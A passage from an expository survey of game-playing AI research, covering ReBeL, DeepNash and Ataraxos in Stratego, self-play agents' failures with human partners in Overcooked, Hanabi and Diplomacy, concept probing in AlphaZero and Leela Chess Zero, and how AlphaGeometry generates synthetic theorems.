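Pluribus and Libratus searched during matches but not during training. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues introduced at Facebook in 2020, searches during both, as AlphaZero does. It can do this because it changes what counts as a position.

In one version of a simple card game, two players each see their own card from a 52-card deck and may fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which requires 156 probabilities. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the player's real card, and everyone can use that action to update the probability that the player holds each card. Neither player has private information in the second version, yet the two versions are strategically the same if the players know each other's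 strategies.

A position in this new game, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Unlike a position defined only by cards and bets, it has a unique value in any two-player zero-sum game, so a network can learn to estimate that value through self-play. DeepStack's network also evaluates beliefs, but it learned from random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random. ReBeL provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In two-player hold'em, it beat a top professional by a statistically significant margin, using much less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs.

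This approach takes more computation as the number of things a player might be hiding grows. A hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, far too many to list with their probabilities.

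### DeepNash

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses neither search nor an explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from self-play alone, which is difficult because in ordinary self-play the players' strategies tend to cycle. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads too often, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, the second switches to heads, and the cycle repeats.

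CFR deals with such cycles by averaging its strategies, but this is awkward with large neural networks. Perolat and colleagues instead changed the rewards so that the current strategy itself converges. Their method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. It picks a reference strategy π_reg and subtracts η log(π(a)/π_reg(a)) from a player's reward for action a, where π is the player's current strategy and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's corresponding penalty is added to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.
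2. Both players learn in this modified game, making actions more likely if they earn more than average. The penalty pulls them towards the reference and stops the cycling, so they settle at a fixed point.
3. The fixed point becomes the new reference.

In one example with η = 0.2, both players in matching pennies begin with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads. At the first fixed point, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. This is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, but repeating the steps moves both players towards 50%.

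In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in both its yearly and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues say the program learned an approximate equilibrium. They also say that computing the best reply to a Stratego strategy is infeasible, so the evidence for an equilibrium comes more from theory and match results than from direct measurement. DeepNash learned without human games, though Vincent de Boer, a former three-time world champion, helped the team find weaknesses in successive versions.

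Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to discount the ranking: most of the best players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including defeats by most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program and so may be biased, but the championship results are consistent with their criticisms.

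### Ataraxos

Ataraxos was the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. One neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. Both started from random weights and improved through self-play, with a penalty that kept their choices varied. The penalty and the size of the networks' updates both started large and shrank during training. Reducing the penalty too fast gave quick early gains but often made the program predictable and easy to exploit, while reducing it too slowly left the program weak.

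Sokota and colleagues then trained a belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Self-play supplies the correct answers automatically, since the computer records where every piece is. The network can generate likely arrangements one piece at a time, so it never has to list every possible arrangement.

Before each move in a match, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network. It tries the available moves against them, lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts the move network's probabilities slightly towards the moves that did better, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities. The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo. Without the term that keeps the new probabilities close to the move network's own, the rating dropped to 1,733, because the search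 relied too heavily on opponents behaving exactly like Ataraxos.

The main training for Ataraxos took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and its belief network took four days on four of them. Sokota and colleagues estimate the total cost at under $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos also needed only about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion.

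Ataraxos played its main match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. This was a better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but less severe than the attacks on KataGo, in which a computer could train against a frozen opponent for millions of moves. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

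Search has also led to progress in other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for fog-of-war chess.

### Generals.io and plain policy gradients

Policy gradient methods reinforce actions that turn out better than expected. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly outperform these general-purpose methods in games with hidden information.

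*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested such a method in an online strategy game. Two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The program started from random weights and trained by playing against the current version of itself. Its only rewards were +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

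A random player almost never finds the enemy base on a full-sized map, so the researchers began with the bases two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder. Each turn lasts half a second, so some of its advantage over humans may come from speed.

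The version that played these games used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was well under way, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains responses to older strategies that no longer come up in self-play.

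## Why self-play agents fail with human partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat people at chess, Go, poker and Stratego. But programs trained the same way often do badly with human teammates, even if they play almost perfectly with copies of themselves.

A very small game shows the problem. Two players each choose left or right without communicating. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If they choose left with probabilities x and y, their average score is

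xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

Each player gains by choosing left more often when the other chooses left more than half the time, and less often when the other chooses left less than half the time. Self-play starts with both players choosing left about half the time. If, by chance, one player starts choosing left slightly more often, the other learns to follow, until both choose left every time. In another training run, chance leads them towards right instead.

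Every run therefore ends with a score of 1. But if half the runs settle on left and half on right, agents from separate runs match only half the time and average 0.5, the same as if they chose at random. Settling on left or right is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only because the partners share it. Cross-play is the test that pairs agents from separate training runs.

The minimax guarantee that protects a poker program is of little use here, because it covers the case in which the other player tries to keep the score down. A player can guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing at random, and no strategy guarantees more, but two cooperating players could get twice that. They also face the lemonade sellers' problem, since they score nothing if one follows the both-left equilibrium and the other follows both-right.

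Human mistakes hurt a program's score more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small examples. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that earns 3 against the best reply, and a human error raises this to 7. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that earns 8 if the partner also plays well, but a human error leaves both with 1, the worst result in the game.

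### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that make coordination difficult. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other.

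The researchers recorded about 16 games between human pairs in each kitchen and trained two networks, on separate parts of the data, to imitate the players. A reinforcement learner trained with one network as its partner, and the other network stood in for a human in the tests. Other agents learned without human data, either through self-play or in a population of agents.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with the human model did much better. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the self-play agents' drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored considerably higher with the same partner. The pattern was weaker with real people, though the agent trained with the human model still scored higher than the self-play agents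 in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some.

In one typical failure, the human is standing next to the dishes and a finished soup. The most efficient plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. A self-play agent expects its partner to follow this plan, so it keeps walking towards the dishes even when the human is obviously about to pick one up.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

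Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to build five stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Private codes emerge in self-play. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" can come to mean "play your leftmost card". Such a code raises the score between training partners but confuses any other partner.

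Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent such codes without using human data. Their method needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. During training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling. Training then maximises

E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

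where J is the pair's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling. A code based on "blue" no longer works, because the partner may see the hint as green.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the method with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, but agents from separate runs usually settle on different ones, and players choosing among the nine at random would average only about 0.11. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, the only one that can't be confused with another, and scores 0.9 in both training and cross-play. The method needs some real difference between the options, so it cannot help in the left-right game, where relabelling swaps the partner's choice half the time and every strategy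 averages 0.5.

In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. The theory behind the method assumes that the partner also uses Other-Play, which human players don't. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) write that the method also requires someone to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find. They instead train a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one below it. The results were competitive, but the test of human compatibility used a human-like bot instead of people. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the symmetries into the network, so that the network has to treat equivalent situations the same way, and reports better Hanabi results than earlier methods of this kind.

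Evidence from real Hanabi players is more limited. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites the k-level work and a 2021 evaluation of human-AI teams by Siu and colleagues as evidence that simple self-play does poorly in Hanabi with people or human-like agents.

### DORA in Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. A player can rarely win without help, so units often support another player's attack. In the no-press version, the players cannot talk and have to form alliances through their moves. A support order works only if it exactly matches the attack, so two allies who disagree about which unit should attack will both fail.

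Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA from random weights, with no human games. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA considers a small set of candidates, finds an approximate equilibrium among them by regret matching, and trains its networks on the result. It finds new candidates by making small local changes to actions that already look good.

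In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top players, after a statistical correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. But an adversary trained against a fixed copy of DORA won 90.5% of games, much as adversaries did against KataGo.

The seven-player results were very different. The comparison program, SearchBot, had learned from human games. Each test placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

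| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like programs, but a human-like program among DORAs was almost helpless. The last two rows are the closest parallel to the left-right game, because agents trained by the same method in two separate runs still could not play well together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably reaches different equilibria in different runs.

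A related program started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Its human starting point had led it to an equilibrium much better suited to human-like players. In Diplomacy with conversation, a program trained from scratch would have even more trouble with human partners, because it would almost certainly not learn English on its own.

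### Diplodocus and human-regularised play

Starting from human data does not keep a program close to human play, because it can drift away during self-play. Diplodocus, the program from the 2022 Diplomacy work, prevents this with a penalty. The researchers first trained a network τ to imitate human players. During self-play, each player i then maximises

u_i(π) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i),

where u_i is the expected score, D_KL measures how far the player's strategy π_i departs from the human model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After many rounds of planning, the probability of an action a becomes roughly proportional to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its average score.

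Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B scores 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is strong enough to keep the agent close to human habits, and the formula gives B a probability of only about 15%. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is so weak that the modest gain in score overrides those habits, and B rises to 94%.

Diplodocus uses both. When it plans, it treats the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, because some people follow habit and others calculate more carefully. It chooses its own moves with a very small λ, except on the first turn. It therefore expects roughly human play from the others and looks for a strong response.

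Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The researchers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion. Each program played 50 games:

| Program | Training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
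| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some player types | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of human play | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games, and the error margins are one standard error. The researchers acknowledge that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is much harder to attribute to luck. DORA scored about average with real people, as it did among bots. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

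Diplodocus depends on human data, since the human model shapes its training throughout. Other researchers have tried to get similar benefits without human games.

### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Two agents can have poor cross-play even when their conventions are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can guess the animal by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even. Self-play agents still fail with new partners because Bob has learned about only the few bulbs used by the Alice he trained with.

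To find out how much of the Overcooked problem is of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents separately and repeatedly recorded situations that arose when they paired them. They then started self-play games from those situations. The agents never trained with each other, so they had no opportunity to agree on a convention. The difference between self-play and cross-play scores shrank in all three kitchens where it had been large:

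| Kitchen | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap with added starting situations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 58% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. That seems right for Forced Coordination but too strong for Coordination Ring, where more than half of the gap remained. Their own version of the game hides information from the players, so agents have to communicate through their actions. Wider experience alone was not enough in that version. Other-Play helped in some kitchens, but every method struggled when partners had to work out a shared code during the game. All these tests used AI partners.

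### Varied partners and varied kitchens

A more common solution is to train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) takes agents from several self-play runs, adds earlier, less skilled versions of each, and trains a new agent to work with all of them. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) keeps self-play but changes the kitchen layout from game to game, so the agent can't rely on a fixed routine.

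Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the training partners by changing their reward. They penalise a partner for getting close to a chosen state, such as standing in a particular place, so it has to find another way to do the task. The main agent trains under the normal reward, partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. The method also tries not to block essential states, such as picking up an ingredient.

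Their cross-play scores in Overcooked show how much each approach helps with new AI partners:

| Training and test | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with its own partner | 158 | 287 | 200 |
| Self-play, in cross-play | 32 | 41 | 10 |
| FCP, in cross-play | 107 | 166 | 140 |
| CEC, in cross-play | 52 | 175 | 81 |
| State blocking, in cross-play | 168 | 316 | 160 |

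In the three kitchens, FCP closed 60%, 51% and 68% of the gap between the first two rows, and CEC closed 16%, 54% and 37%. State blocking closed 79% of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than 100% in the other two kitchens. The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each kitchen.

In another task, four agents must spread out to four different goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Self-play scored 990 with its own partners but 77 in cross-play, where FCP scored 236 and state blocking scored 957. The agents can see each other, so a flexible agent can watch where the others are going and take the remaining goal. It could not do this in the left-right game, where both players choose at once.

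A varied set of simulated partners can still leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who prefers to cook with tomatoes. An FCP agent ignores this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but all pursued the same reward.

Tests with real people have nevertheless been encouraging. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi, which trains with a deliberately varied set of conventions, scored above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

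Kang and colleagues ran a larger study in which 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods and five kitchens. Participants did not know which method they were playing with. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. It also came first in separate tests with imitation models trained on human games. Scores with people were generally lower than scores with AI partners.

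*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) found that varied environments alone do not stop agents from forming conventions. In a foraging task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. CEC handled new goal locations well, but when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as the paper's own method, CECP. CECP first trains several agents by self-play across many generated environments, then trains another agent to cooperate with all of them in those environments. That agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

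In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with CECP and one with each of five other methods, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher on average than each of the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other methods had. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. In separate tests with imitation models across the five standard kitchens, CECP again came first.

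Neither of the 2026 studies compared its method with an agent trained on a model of human play, like the one Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Training with simulated variety now clearly works better than ordinary self-play when the partner is human, but these experiments don't show whether it works as well as training with human data.

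## Whether self-play systems rediscover human concepts

Chess players judge positions using concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. AlphaZero may have worked out these concepts even though it learned only from its own games. Researchers had already found human-understandable concepts in image and language networks, but those networks had learned from human data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study AlphaZero because any concepts they found there could not have come from human examples.

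### Concept probing

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a human concept from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing an input. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each produces 16,384 activations for every position. To probe for king safety, researchers also need a program that can score it in any position. McGrath and colleagues took many such scores from Stockfish, which has separate formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote 116 more for specific features such as forks and pins.

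For each numerical concept, they fitted the model

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations in one layer, w holds a weight for each activation and b is a constant. The fitting used about 100,000 positions from human games and penalised large weights, so that the probe relied on only a few activations. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions and calculated

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

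where c is the true score of a position and c̄ is the average score. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

A high r² does not by itself show that the network has learned a concept. The number of pieces on each side, for example, is easy to read from the board, so a probe for it will succeed even if the network has learned nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the network's raw input for comparison. As a second control, they replaced the concept with random numbers, to check that a probe with so many activations available could not fit arbitrary values. They also repeated the same probing procedure at many points in training, so any improvement had to come from changes in the network.

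Everything a network computes follows from the board, so it cannot add information about a position, but it can put that information into a form that a simple model can read. A successful probe shows that the network has done this. It does not show that the network uses the information to choose moves, or that it represents king safety itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also say that no particular r² establishes that a concept is present, and that a probe can fail because the information is spread over too many activations.

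### What AlphaZero learned during training

Many concepts started to become predictable around step 32,000 of the million-step training run. The broadest of these was Stockfish's total score for a position. Its r² was very low early on, began to rise substantially after step 16,000, and exceeded 0.75 in the tenth layer by step 64,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

Concepts also appeared at different depths in the network. Probes for checks and possible queen captures became more accurate over the first few layers, and the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, instead of leaving this entirely to the search. The difference in material was easiest to predict from an early layer and harder from later ones, perhaps because the network uses it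 for an intermediate calculation and then discards it. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, never became predictable.

Even the largest errors followed a pattern. In 12 positions, the probe's prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search looks deeper during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to take it into account.

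The researchers also reversed the test by using human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. When they used only differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn for each piece. When they used broader concepts, material began to matter at training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility mattered from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, had reached similar conclusions from games between successive versions before seeing these measurements. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material and that later versions improved mainly in king safety.

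### Openings compared with human history

AlphaZero learned standard openings quickly. Between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, the probability its network gave to the four most familiar replies to 1. e4 (moving the king's pawn two squares) rose from about 20% to 80%.

But its openings developed in a different order from human ones. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, where 0 means that everyone plays the same move and 4.32 means that all 20 legal moves are equally common. Human games from before 1800 nearly all began with 1. e4, and variety rose from 0.33 bits in that period to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's variety fell during training, from 4.32 bits to about 3. Much of this contrast comes from the starting point, since an untrained network gives every move roughly the same probability.

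Training runs that learn from the same rules can come to prefer different moves by chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which McGrath and colleagues describe as nearly equal in theory. Two of four training runs strongly preferred the traditional reply, 3...a6. The other two preferred the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, which human players long considered slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. The rules did not determine this choice, just as they do not determine which convention two self-play partners adopt.

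### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, a program trained by AlphaZero's method. They removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

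In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this by activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. They run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, on which the best move is different.
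3. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for a single square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. They measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

Leela normally takes earlier positions as input as well as the current one. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Jenner and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to take only the current position as input, which makes it easier to create altered positions.

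Patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in this puzzle, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

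These results show that the network sometimes uses look-ahead, but not how often. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Many of these begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures, and the effects were smaller in the puzzles that do not.

The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these positions showed look-ahead working much as usual. The network typically replaced a check or a capture with a quiet move, even though its own evaluation favoured the position after the correct move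 in 97% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers of Leela's network increasingly favour safe positions over aggressive ones. When they pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. This is better evidence than a probe can give that a concept close to king safety influences Leela's moves, though on these puzzles it makes them worse. Leela normally also uses search, which would usually find the right move because it would concentrate almost entirely on the solution.

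### Looking for concepts that humans lack

The AlphaZero probes tested only for human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find new concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They collected positions in which the final version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a version rated 75 Elo points lower, because the final version's move probably depended on something it had learned late in training.

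For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and some inferior alternatives. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, called a concept vector, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred line and in an inferior one. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries. The vector is supposed to capture whatever the preferred line has more of, such as space or active pieces. For some plans, they reversed the inequality, because the purpose of a plan can be to avoid something. To check the method, they extracted vectors for known strategic themes and added them to the network's activations, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes.

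Most of the candidate vectors failed one of two tests, the first of which was for teachability. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept is useful, this training should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

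The second test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activation patterns for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. This only shows that a concept is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games, because human players might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

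Four grandmasters then took part in the study: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning was not wrong. The paper reports the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

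| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All the grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also describe no control group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they made this comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may therefore have learned AlphaZero's general style, or what sort of answer the puzzles required. The student network also got better at random positions after studying a single concept, so some general improvement is likely.

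The grandmasters' comments suggest that AlphaZero mostly uses familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. Schut and colleagues say that human players already know this trick. The unusual part is that the weakened pawn structure later lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for two lesser pieces and a lasting advantage. More generally, they found that AlphaZero values material less than people do and more readily switches play from one side of the board to the other.

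### Why the concepts overlap

Any strong chess player, human or program, may have to learn certain concepts. A player who does not know that a queen is worth more than a knight will lose games. This would explain why separate training runs developed the same concepts at similar times, and why AlphaZero's piece values were close to human ones. It also fits the Ruy Lopez finding, since the runs differed where the choice of move has little effect on the game's outcome.

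The other possibility is that researchers found human concepts because they had no others to look for. McGrath and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using an algorithm to break the activations into recurring patterns, without giving it any concepts. Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as one that matched the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square. But most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

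This bias cannot explain the successful probes, because looking for a concept does not make it predictable on new positions, and the controls make it unlikely that the probes would have succeeded if AlphaZero had not learned the concepts. AlphaZero therefore almost certainly learned some of what human players know. But because the probes tested only for human concepts, they cannot show how much of its knowledge is of this kind. Schut and colleagues' vectors are only weak evidence about what else it might know.

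The shared concepts are also about chess rather than the people who play it, which matters for proposals such as STEM AI. In one of Schut and colleagues' puzzles, AlphaZero immediately forces a draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes. Self-play had not rewarded AlphaZero for expecting human mistakes.

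## Generating geometry theorems with a symbolic engine

A game program can practice endlessly against itself, but a program that proves theorems has no opponent, so it needs a supply of problems with correct proofs. Few human proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, especially in geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, avoided this shortage by training DeepMind's AlphaGeometry on 100 million computer-generated theorems.

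AlphaGeometry combines a small language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from given facts by fixed rules. The engine does all the deduction, and the language model suggests new points to add to the diagram when the engine cannot finish a proof.

### How the engine derives facts

One half of the engine, the deductive database (DD), applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". For example, if two triangles have sides of the same three lengths, then they also have the same three angles.

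The other half, algebraic reasoning (AR), handles long chains of equal angles, lengths and ratios. It writes each equality as a linear equation and solves the equations together. Suppose a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

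The two halves run alternately, each using the other's results, until neither produces anything new. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

### From a random diagram to a training example

The same engine produces the training data:

1. A sampler builds a random diagram one point at a time. A new point might be the midpoint of a segment or the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Building diagrams this way avoids contradictory premises.
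2. The engine derives every fact it can and records which earlier facts each step used.
3. The program picks a derived fact N and traces it back through this record. The traceback returns a proof, G(N), and the set P of premises that the proof needs.
4. The program compares the points in P with the points needed to state N. If only the proof needs a point, the program moves it out of the problem and into the proof, where it becomes an auxiliary construction.
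5. The program tries removing auxiliary points and reruns the engine, to make sure that the proof really needs them.

Each result becomes a line of text containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate auxiliary constructions with the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. Suppose the sampler has drawn a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and another point E on AB. The engine can then reason as follows:

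- BD = DC, because D is the midpoint of BC.
- AB = AC by assumption, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD.
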